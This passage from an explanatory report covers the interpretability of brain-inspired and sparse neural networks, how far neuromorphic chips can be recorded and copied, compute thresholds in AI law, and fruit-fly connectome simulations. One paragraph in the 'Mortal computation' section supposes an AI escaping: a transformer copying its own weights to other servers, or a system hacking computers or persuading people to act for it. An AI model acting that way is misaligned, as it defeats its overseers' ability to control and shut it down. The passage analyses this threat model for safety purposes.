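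### Dragon Hatchling

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model with sparse activity and several other brain-like features. Its neurons have two sets of connections. Training sets the first, which then stay fixed. The second are fast weights, which change with every token and serve as working memory. They follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another:

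σ(i, j) ← σ(i, j) + Y(i) X(j)

Here σ(i, j) is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and Y(i) and X(j) are the activities of neurons i and j. Suppose a text about a red ship activates a "ship" neuron at 0.8 and then a "red" neuron at 0.5. The connection from "ship" to "red" grows by 0.4, which stores a fact from the text in a single synapse. When "ship" becomes active again later, it also raises the activity of "red".

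This describes the model in theory. The version that Kosowski and colleagues trained, BDH-GPU, never stores the table of synapses. It keeps a compressed summary, which it updates by linear attention, the same general method that SpikingBrain2.0 uses in most of its layers. Researchers reconstruct the synapses from the model's activity. In one of the trained models, each attention head has 8,192 neurons, so a full table would have about 67 million entries, while the summary has about 2 million. The Hebbian rule also applies only to working memory, since ordinary backpropagation sets the fixed connections.

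The sparse activity comes from a threshold that turns negative values into zero. In one of the model's two sets of activity values, only about 5 percent are above zero. Kosowski and colleagues got this result without a training penalty for activity. The fixed connections are not sparse in the same sense, because the researchers produced a sparse wiring graph by discarding every connection below a chosen strength. In one example this left 46,820 connections among 8,192 neurons, or about 0.07 percent of the possible ones, but the model still uses the discarded connections in its computation.

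Their main evidence for readability comes from a model trained to translate transcripts of the European Parliament. They searched the reconstructed synapses for ones that distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences, and found a "currency synapse" and a "country synapse". The currency synapse grew stronger after both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". To test it, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. They compared every currency sentence with every politics sentence, and the currency sentence had the higher synapse value in about 95 percent of the 2,500 pairs.

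Synapses might be more selective than neurons, plausibly because a synapse strengthens only when both of its neurons are active. If each neuron were active for 5 percent of tokens, independently of the other, both would be active for only one token in 400.

However, the test doesn't show that single synapses generally track single concepts. It covers one synapse and one contrasting topic, so a synapse that responded to money or trade in general might have passed too. Using new sentences guards against a chance match in the original search, but it doesn't show how many of the millions of other synapses have a recognisable meaning. Kosowski and colleagues didn't weaken the synapse to see whether the translation of currency names got worse, or run the same search on a transformer. The result is therefore like a successful probe that nobody has followed up with an intervention.

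In a second experiment, Kosowski and colleagues measured how many neurons were active in a model with 65,536 neurons. They trained it on sequences of letters in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In the second layer, between 4 and 7.5 percent of neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5 percent during the repetitions. An observer could use the share of active neurons as a rough signal of how surprising the input is to the model, but the experiment doesn't test whether any neuron has a clear meaning.

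In the closest thing to a causal test, researchers trained one copy of a small translation model on French and another on Portuguese, then put their neurons side by side in one model without further training. If each copy kept its concepts in separate neurons, the combined model should have both sets of skills. It translated both languages into English nearly as well as the specialised copies, but when it translated from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish in the same sentence. The researchers had averaged the parameters that don't belong to particular neurons, including those that choose the output, which may have caused part of the problem. The test therefore doesn't settle how separate the concepts were.

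Kosowski and colleagues work for Pathway, which has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, is a co-author and discussed the company's push beyond transformers in Lorica's *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026). The company also promotes the paper alongside its data products in *Second most popular AI paper of the year in 2025*. The original paper found that the model matched transformers built like GPT-2 at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Outside work has mostly looked at performance. *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, an independent comparison at 25 to 100 million parameters, found that the model's prediction loss was 0.5 to 0.6 lower than that of any of four alternatives. But the model got slightly worse as it grew, which suggests that the training set-up was far from ideal, and prediction loss doesn't measure whether the synapses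 can be interpreted. Codesota, a website that summarises AI papers, notes that the original paper offers no interpretability benchmark against sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI tested sparse wiring in transformers similar to GPT-2, which they trained on Python code (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point where they measured them.

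Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. A circuit is made of nodes, which are very small parts of the network, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The program froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. Because a node is either in the circuit or out of it, the search needs a surrogate gradient, as training a spiking network does.

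On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark for a string has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks the position of the opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

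Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested inside other lists. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should miss nesting in long lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly signals a nested list, but the same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, which does not. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

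Even these circuits each took about a day of a researcher's time, and they are not fully separate from the rest of the model. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought that someone could find the quotation circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

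### The price of readability

At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the nonzero weights could occupy more positions and each neuron had fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the leading language models have many billions.

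The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would be less efficient, because it would need extra space to route each weight separately. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

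They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model along with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense transformer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. For a larger model, the researchers suggest explaining only one important area, such as deception, instead of everything the model does.

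### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A small circuit is useful for oversight only if the full model uses it. When Gao and colleagues removed their circuits, performance on the tasks dropped badly, which is some evidence that the model uses them. But they acknowledged that the circuits did not fully pass a stricter test than freezing supposedly irrelevant nodes at their averages. In the stricter test, researchers must be able to swap any two values that their explanation treats as equivalent, and give any supposedly irrelevant node any of its normal values, without affecting the result.

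A 2026 replication showed that this concern was justified. In similar models trained on simple stories, the sparse ones again had smaller circuits, clearly on two language tasks and less consistently on a third. Pruning was then tested on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing in ordinary stories would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

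Pruning could also find the wrong mechanism for a real task. After "When Anna was at the shop, Tom called", the next word should be "her". A circuit can get this right by using the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second, but the two methods give different answers if Tom is replaced by another woman. The full model was correct in 81 percent of such same-gender sentences, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. But the pruning data included only pairs of a man and a woman, so either method could reproduce the model's answers. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when the genders matched, which shows that they used a method the model did not rely on.

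These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. When it used averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's bracket circuit has stronger support, because it correctly predicted new mistakes in the full model. The 16-fold difference in average circuit size is harder to trust because it depends on the pruning method.

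### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning altogether. They set a single weight to zero, found the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One rule, for example, was that the current word is "import" or "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

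recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_0) / (L_removed − L_0)

Here L_0 is the original model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it under the rule lowers the loss to 2.0001. The recovery is 0.9, or 90 percent of the added loss. The opposite rule, which restores the weight everywhere else, should recover very little. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 percent of the added loss, the opposite rule recovered at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

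Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked the rules on ten new samples of text. In OpenAI's sparse code model, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights they tested had a rule that held up reliably. The most informative comparison is between two models with the same architecture trained on the same simple stories, where the figure was 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on more varied text, had 0.4 percent. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages considerably but not the order of the four models.

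This is better evidence that sparse training helps, because the rules had to work across the kind of text the model learned from, not only on one chosen task. One neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero inputs, and separate rules linked some of them to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Still, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. This may be partly because the rules mostly depended on one word and its neighbours, so they couldn't easily express a condition such as being inside an open quotation. A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. A single weight is probably the wrong unit to study in a dense model, where removing any one weight rarely has much effect.

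### Sparse circuits in ordinary language models

Some circuits in dense transformers involve only a small share of the neurons, which is evidence against the idea that these models are hopelessly tangled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model about a hundred times larger than Pythia-70m. The circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 neurons in the feed-forward layers were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and freezing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. The circuit was about as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features.

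Earlier studies had missed this partly because they examined the output of each feed-forward layer instead of its neurons. A feed-forward layer first computes the activity of its neurons and then mixes them into an output vector. Circuits built from the individual entries of that vector were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons, probably because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that individual output entries lack. Arora and colleagues also used a better method of estimating each neuron's effect.

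This makes OpenAI's comparison harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues counted both neurons and the channels that read from and write to the residual stream. A dense model can spread information across those channels even when only a few of its neurons matter, so part of the 16-fold difference may come from including the channels in the count.

But a small circuit for one task does not mean that each neuron has one meaning. The same neuron could help with verb agreement, French spelling and many other tasks. Arora and colleagues left attention working normally when they froze the other feed-forward neurons, so their circuit covers only part of the computation. They also used short sentences built from templates. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary greatly from one example to another, which suggests that more varied text would be harder to explain. Even so, ordinary transformers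 may be easier to analyse one behaviour at a time than people often assume, while sparse models keep an advantage for working out what a part does across all text.

### Resemblance or sparsity

The best evidence of a gain in readability comes from weight-sparse transformers, which have no spikes or Hebbian memory and learn by backpropagation. So a network does not need to be brain-like in other ways to get this gain. Dragon Hatchling might offer a further gain, but nobody has separated the effect of its Hebbian memory from that of its sparse, positive activity. To do so, researchers could train a transformer with equally sparse activity on the same text, then compare the share of neurons in each model that pass a test like Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's.

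Copying the brain's sparsity might not help. Kosowski and colleagues put the human brain at about 80 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses. That is about one in 64 million of the possible connections, far sparser than OpenAI's models. But each neuron still has about 1,250 synapses on average, compared with nine inputs for the number-detecting neuron in the sparse code model. The pressure to keep concepts separate depends on how many connections each neuron has, and a neuron with 1,250 has more than enough to read one concept from ten places.

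Gao and colleagues found that some sparsity of activity improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but too much made it worse. Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits, but tended to make their activity harder to replace with simple on-off signals. A network that combined very sparse wiring with spikes could therefore be less readable than one with sparse wiring alone.

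## What neuromorphic chips let an observer read, copy and repeat

Researchers who probe or patch a network usually run it on ordinary processors, where they can record any activation, copy the weights to another machine, and repeat a run to see what one change does. Repeating a run exactly already takes some care on graphics processors, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Neuromorphic hardware can also make recording and copying harder. How much harder depends mainly on whether the chip is digital or analogue and whether it learns.

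### Digital and analogue chips

A digital neuromorphic chip stores a neuron's voltage as a number and updates it with a program. SpiNNaker2 and Intel's Loihi 2 both work this way. Each SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 small processor cores, and The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* reports that the system isn't limited to spiking neurons.

In an analogue chip, the neuron's voltage is a real voltage in a circuit. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that such a machine executes no list of instructions. Engineers connect circuits whose physical behaviour follows the equations they want to solve. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip with analogue neurons and synapses, has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each. Memristive chips go further and store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device. A voltage V across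 a conductance G produces a current GV, and currents that meet on a wire add up:

I = Σ G_i V_i

If 0.2 volts is applied to a conductance of 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts to one of 30, the wire they share carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. That current is a weighted sum of the voltages, with the conductances as weights. The chip doesn't store either weight as a number, so an observer has to measure them.

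The largest neuromorphic machines are digital. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes a SpiNNaker2 system with 35,000 chips and over five million cores. It can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, according to NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025). China's Darwin Monkey supports fewer, about 2.3 billion across its 960 chips, according to Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

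Neuron counts are a loose measure, though. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world's largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) reports at least 10.5 billion neurons for a planned machine with only 656,640 cores. That would be about 16,000 neurons per core, against about 1,000 in Dresden, so the two figures probably assume very different neurons or workloads. In November, Peddie (2026) reported in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* on a system with the same number of cores as the Leipzig design.

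### Reading a digital chip

In principle, an observer can read almost everything on a digital chip. Probes on the first Loihi could measure spikes, voltages, input currents, weights and the traces that the chip uses for learning, according to *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019). But probes take up resources. In *A Spiking Central Pattern Generator for the control of a simulated lamprey* (2021), they reduced the largest network that fitted on a Loihi board from about 30,000 neurons to about 22,000. Reading continuously also slowed the chip dramatically in *Solving a steady-state PDE using spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware* (2020), so the researchers added neurons that never lose charge to accumulate the results, and read their voltages only at the end.

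Loihi 2 has similar limits. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons but had only 992 spike counters, so they assigned one counter to each core and had every spike carry its neuron's number. If two neurons on a core fired in the same time step, the counter added both to its total but kept only one neuron's number.

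This lost less than 0.1 percent of the spikes, but only about 0.3 percent of the neurons were active in the experiment. It would lose far more in a busier network. Each core held about 96 neurons on average. If they all fired independently 10 times a second, the recording would lose the neuron's number for about 5 percent of spikes at time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and for more than a third at steps of 1 millisecond. Recording also slowed the run so much that Wang and colleagues turned it off to measure the chip's speed.

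### The cost of logging every spike

Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, shows how much data a complete record would involve. Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons. Suppose that each fires 10 times a second, and that the log uses 4 bytes for the neuron's number and 4 for the time of each spike:

1.15 × 10⁹ neurons × 10 spikes per second × 8 bytes = 92 gigabytes per second

A log of one hour of activity would take up about 330 terabytes. Intel reports that the machine can run this many neurons up to 20 times faster than a human brain. At that speed, the log would grow by 1.84 terabytes per second, more than a third of the 5 terabytes per second that the links between the machine's chips can carry. At 40 spikes per second, the highest rate that Wang and colleagues tried, the log would grow by 7.4 terabytes per second, more than those links can carry.

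Better coding would shrink the log. For example, writing the time once per step instead of once per spike would nearly halve it. But the log would still leave out the voltages. Recording each voltage as a 2-byte number once per millisecond would produce 2.3 terabytes of data per second, even at the brain's own speed.

Developers don't routinely save every activation of a large transformer either. They can save the text and rerun the model later with whatever measurements they want. An observer could do the same with a repeatable neuromorphic system. On a Loihi 2 chip with 992 counters for 11,500 neurons, 12 identical runs would be enough to cover every neuron if the observer moved the counters each time.

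### Repeating a run on a digital chip

Neuromorphic chips are often asynchronous: no single clock drives every part, and circuits act when a message reaches them. Messages can therefore arrive in a different order each time. On Loihi 2 the order need not change the result, because a neuron adds up all its input for a time step before it updates, and whole numbers give the same sum in any order. Its random number generators follow a fixed formula, so restarting them from the same value should produce the same sequence. A run on Loihi 2 could therefore be easier to repeat than one on a graphics processor.

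Wang and colleagues' results support part of this. The chips' firing rates differed from those in the original software simulation, mainly because the chips capped very large weights and delivered outside input in a simpler way. When the researchers made the same two changes in software, the rates matched. An observer could therefore study the network in software, without the chips' limits on readout. This would be slower, since the simulator needed 2.7 seconds for each second of fly activity and the chips needed about 0.05. However, the researchers compared average rates over ten trials with random input. This is weaker evidence than a match of every spike, which a researcher would need before combining the readings of 12 runs.

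Runs on SpiNNaker2 may be harder to repeat. Its cores keep their own time, so a slightly late message could count towards the next step. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* reports that the chip can also draw random numbers from thermal noise. These numbers can't be regenerated from a saved seed, so a program that used them would have to store them all to make a run repeatable.

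### Mismatch, noise and drift

Two analogue neurons with the same settings behave slightly differently because no two transistors are manufactured exactly alike. This device mismatch stays constant, so engineers can measure and partly correct it. Other disturbances, including thermal noise and interference between neighbouring circuits, change from moment to moment. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) shows the effect of these changing disturbances on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype. A neuron received the same input spikes twice, with the same settings, but its voltage, spike times and firing rate differed between trials.

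Small differences have large effects near a threshold. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron from the first worked example has a threshold of 1 and takes about 79 milliseconds to fire with a steady input of RI = 1.02. If mismatch raises the threshold by 5 percent, to 1.05, the voltage levels off at 1.02 and the neuron never fires. With a stronger input of RI = 1.5, the same mismatch delays the spike by only about 2 milliseconds. A weight that works on one chip can therefore be useless on another if it only just brings the neuron past its threshold.

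Calibration narrows these differences. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) measured the firing rates on each BrainScaleS-2 chip and stored a separate set of corrections for each one. In *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (2022), all 128 calibrated neurons reproduced a range of target firing patterns, with only slight deviations in the number and timing of their spikes. Calibration was less successful on the older BrainScaleS-1. In *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018), it brought the average effect of an incoming spike closer to the target of 3 millivolts, but the individual effects still varied widely. The remaining differences may be tolerable in a network that relies on average firing rates but not in one that relies on exact spike timing.

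Measuring the chip introduces errors of its own. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that on BrainScaleS-1, each group of 512 neurons shared two outputs for voltage recordings, and every neuron's amplifier added its own constant offset. An observer could record only two neurons at a time, so covering the group would take 256 recordings. Each would come from a slightly different run, whereas a digital chip could repeat the same run exactly. The observer could still learn how each neuron behaves on average, but could not reconstruct how all 512 interacted at one moment.

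Memristive devices may also drift, which means that their conductance changes after programming. Engineers often model drift in phase-change memory, one type of such device, as

G(t) = G₀ (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ and ν sets the speed of the drift. If ν is 0.05, a conductance measured one second after programming falls to about 57 percent of its value within a day. One correction factor could repair this if every device drifted equally. But a neighbour with ν = 0.06 would fall to about 51 percent, so the ratio between the two weights would change by more than a tenth. A list of weights that was accurate yesterday might not describe the network today.

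### Learning on the chip

According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, the first Loihi changed its weights as it operated, using running traces of recent spikes, two extra variables for each synapse, and signals for reward and punishment. A copy of the weights alone would act like the original at first but, without these other values, might learn differently from the same experience.

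Operators can freeze a digital chip that learns in this way by switching learning off, as Wang and colleagues in effect did by keeping every weight fixed, or they can pause the chip and save its full state. At one byte each, the 128 billion synapses in Hala Point would fill only 128 gigabytes. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that such learning ends inspectable weights, because auditors can't easily freeze or replicate a system that keeps changing. That overstates the problem for digital chips, but the argument is stronger for analogue ones, where every saved weight is a measurement with some error.

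Kashif and colleagues also propose a less demanding check. Many chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule changes a synapse, so an operator could log the fraction of weights that changed. A sudden rise would reveal that the system was learning or that someone had tampered with it. But even a fraction of one in a million would mean 128,000 changed synapses in a machine the size of Hala Point, and the fraction doesn't show which synapses changed or what they affect.

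### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described a kind of computer in which copying would fail by design. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) notes that digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacturing so that the same program can run on any of them. A low-power analogue computer could instead learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own circuits. What it learned would then work only on that hardware and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

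A circuit with one weight shows how this happens. Suppose its output is the input times the weight times the gain of an amplifier, and the output should equal the input. If the gain on chip A is 0.8, learning will settle on a weight of 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, without anyone having to know the gain. If the gain on chip B is 1.1, the same weight makes the output 1.375 times the input, and three such stages in a row make it about 2.6 times the input. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) makes the general point that learning can work around manufacturing differences, but that doing so ties each network to its own device.

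An engineer who could measure both gains would change the weight to 0.91 for chip B. Mortality is therefore a matter of degree, and good calibration reduces it. Ulmann and colleagues also review a proof that digital computers can compute everything an idealised analogue computer can, provided that the analogue computation tolerates small disturbances. A digital copy of such a computation is therefore mathematically possible, but making one would require measuring billions of devices precisely enough, which might cost more than training a new network.

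Researchers would find a mortal system hard to study because they couldn't run an experiment on many identical copies or restore a backup after a damaging intervention. A finding about one device might not hold for another with the same training, whereas a circuit found in one copy of a transformer exists in every copy. Hinton's alternative to copying is to train a second device to imitate the first one's outputs, a process he calls slow and painful. The second device might also use a different mechanism to produce those outputs.

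The same obstacle would hinder a system that tried to escape. A transformer that got hold of its own weights could copy itself to any suitable server, and switching off the original wouldn't stop the copy. A mortal system's weights would be nearly useless on another chip. The system would have to train a replacement by imitation, which takes time and computing power and gives people more chances to notice. But it could still do harm without moving, such as by breaking into other computers over the internet or persuading people to act for it.

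Developers may have little reason to build such systems at scale. Hinton points out that thousands of copies of a digital model can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, which mortal devices can't do. He also says that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware. A company that wants to serve millions of users from one trained model would need large energy savings to make up for losing the ability to copy it.

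### When the chip is part of the model

Much neuromorphic hardware raises none of these problems because it only runs a model that someone trained elsewhere. SpikingBrain2.0, for instance, was trained on graphics processors and can still run on them. Researchers can study the original model with the usual tools, but they then need to check that the chip's version behaves the same way, because converting a model usually involves rounding. For IBM's NorthPole, a digital neuromorphic chip, engineers reduced a language model's weights and activations to 4 bits each.

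If a chip running a converted model burned, the developers would lose only the hardware. If a digital chip had been learning, they would also lose whatever it had learned since the last saved state. If an analogue chip had learned to use its own irregularities, they could lose the trained system itself, because the chip's physics was part of the model. This doesn't apply to every analogue chip, since engineers can also load an existing model onto a well-calibrated one and keep the original file.

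### Counting training operations

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of a model's capabilities. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which it defines as operations on floating-point numbers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A 2023 US executive order used the same wording and number, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

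Kashif and colleagues consider such thresholds inapplicable to neuromorphic systems, and the choice of unit partly supports their view. To compute a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs once, an ordinary processor performs about 2 million floating-point operations. If 2 percent of the inputs spike in each of ten time steps, a spiking chip performs 200,000 additions. If those additions use integers, none are floating-point operations, so under a literal reading none would count toward the European threshold, while all 200,000 would count toward the Californian one. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) notes that the chip has built-in counters for synaptic operations. Operators could therefore report a number, but there is no fixed rate for converting it into the operations of a transformer.

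Analogue chips have no separate operations to count. Running time can't replace that count, because circuits can solve the same equations at different speeds. Ulmann and colleagues describe a better theoretical measure, the length of the path that the system's variables trace as they change, but a regulator couldn't easily measure that on a real chip.

For now, though, the gap is mostly theoretical. Kashif and colleagues' main evidence is NorthPole's efficiency at running a trained language model, whereas the laws count the operations used in training. A transformer converted for neuromorphic hardware still took the same number of operations to train. Neuromorphic machines are also too small for anyone to hide a leading model's training on them. At Hala Point's top rate of 20 quadrillion operations per second, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 16 years, and reaching 10²⁶ would take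 about 158 years.

If larger machines close the gap, regulators will need other measures. Kashif and colleagues suggest that chipmakers publish the energy needed for one output on a standard task. For recognising a handwritten digit, they cite about 0.0025 millijoules on Loihi 2 and 10 to 30 millijoules on graphics processors. This figure shows how efficient a chip is, but a more efficient chip can run a more capable model on the same power. EU law already offers a more suitable option, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. Capability tests work on any hardware, though a regulator might have to repeat them for every mortal device.

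## What a complete wiring diagram reveals about behaviour

The operators of an emulated brain could read every voltage, silence any neuron and rerun the same second of activity as often as they liked. No neuroscientist has that access to a living brain. Researchers have had similar access to transformers for years, but they still can't explain most of what the models do.

Small animals are a good test of how much it helps to be able to inspect a simulated brain. Even with that access, the simulation can fail to behave like the animal because the wiring diagram it was built from is missing something, or it can behave like the animal without anyone knowing why.

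### From map to simulation

To map a fly's brain, researchers stain it with heavy metals, slice it thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the first complete fly connectome took 33 person-years, according to Mineault. The finished map is a table in which entry n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

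A simulation needs more than the table, which doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts, how long a signal takes to arrive or how easily each neuron fires. Electron microscopy tends to miss gap junctions, which join neurons electrically. The table also leaves out the neuromodulators that change how neurons respond, for example when the fly is hungry, and the rules by which synapses change with experience.

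Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps with very simple assumptions. Their model of the fruit fly's brain has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same threshold, leak and delay. The weight of a connection is

w_ij = ± n_ij × 0.275 mV

with a plus sign if neuron j excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. The signs come from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. The constant 0.275 was the only number the researchers tuned. They chose it so that strong input from sugar-sensing neurons made one motor neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

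A single synapse in the model has little effect. A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. Each incoming spike adds the synapse's weight to an input that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the membrane responds more slowly, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The voltage therefore peaks at only about 16 percent of the weight, or 0.043 millivolts per synapse, so a resting neuron needs about 162 excitatory synapses acting together to fire. Without outside input, no neuron in the model fires.

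### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others responded. They then activated and silenced the 200 most active neurons one at a time to see which affected MN9. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond, and that eight of them could activate MN9.

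For a broader test, the researchers bred flies in which light activates a chosen cell type, and checked the model's predictions for 106 types. The model predicted that 11 would activate MN9, and 10 of those made the fly lift its proboscis. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 also made the fly lift it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92, so the 10 correct predictions out of 11 are better evidence for the model than the total. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 percent were right. Excluding these 106, 84 percent were right.

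These results depended on the wiring. The sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. In the model, a little-understood group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed MN9, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, fewer flies reached for weak sugar, as the model had predicted.

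Simulating the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae revealed an effect that is hard to see in the table of connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same interneuron, with 103 and 78 synapses, so going by the counts, both should activate it. In the model, only the first group did so strongly, which matched recordings from living flies. When the researchers silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group activated the interneuron too. This suggests that inhibition normally suppresses the second group's effect, though the researchers had not yet tested this in flies.

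Most of the model's mistakes also have likely explanations. One cell type that triggers feeding probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor, which has no effect in the model because the inhibitor is already silent. Another seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Some of the model's successes depend on a guess that glutamate, a transmitter that can excite or inhibit in flies, is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

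### When the map leaves something out

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same parameters to a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The network has 172,433 neurons. The team tested 15 pathways with known roles, writing down what would count as success before each test, and seven passed.

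One pathway that failed in the simulation when built from the map alone controls the fly's escape jump. In the animal, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump by making a leg motor neuron fire, and electrical connections called gap junctions carry the signal between them. The map contains only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons, about 0.5 percent of the motor neuron's input. When the researchers manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron began to respond. At 208, it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre.

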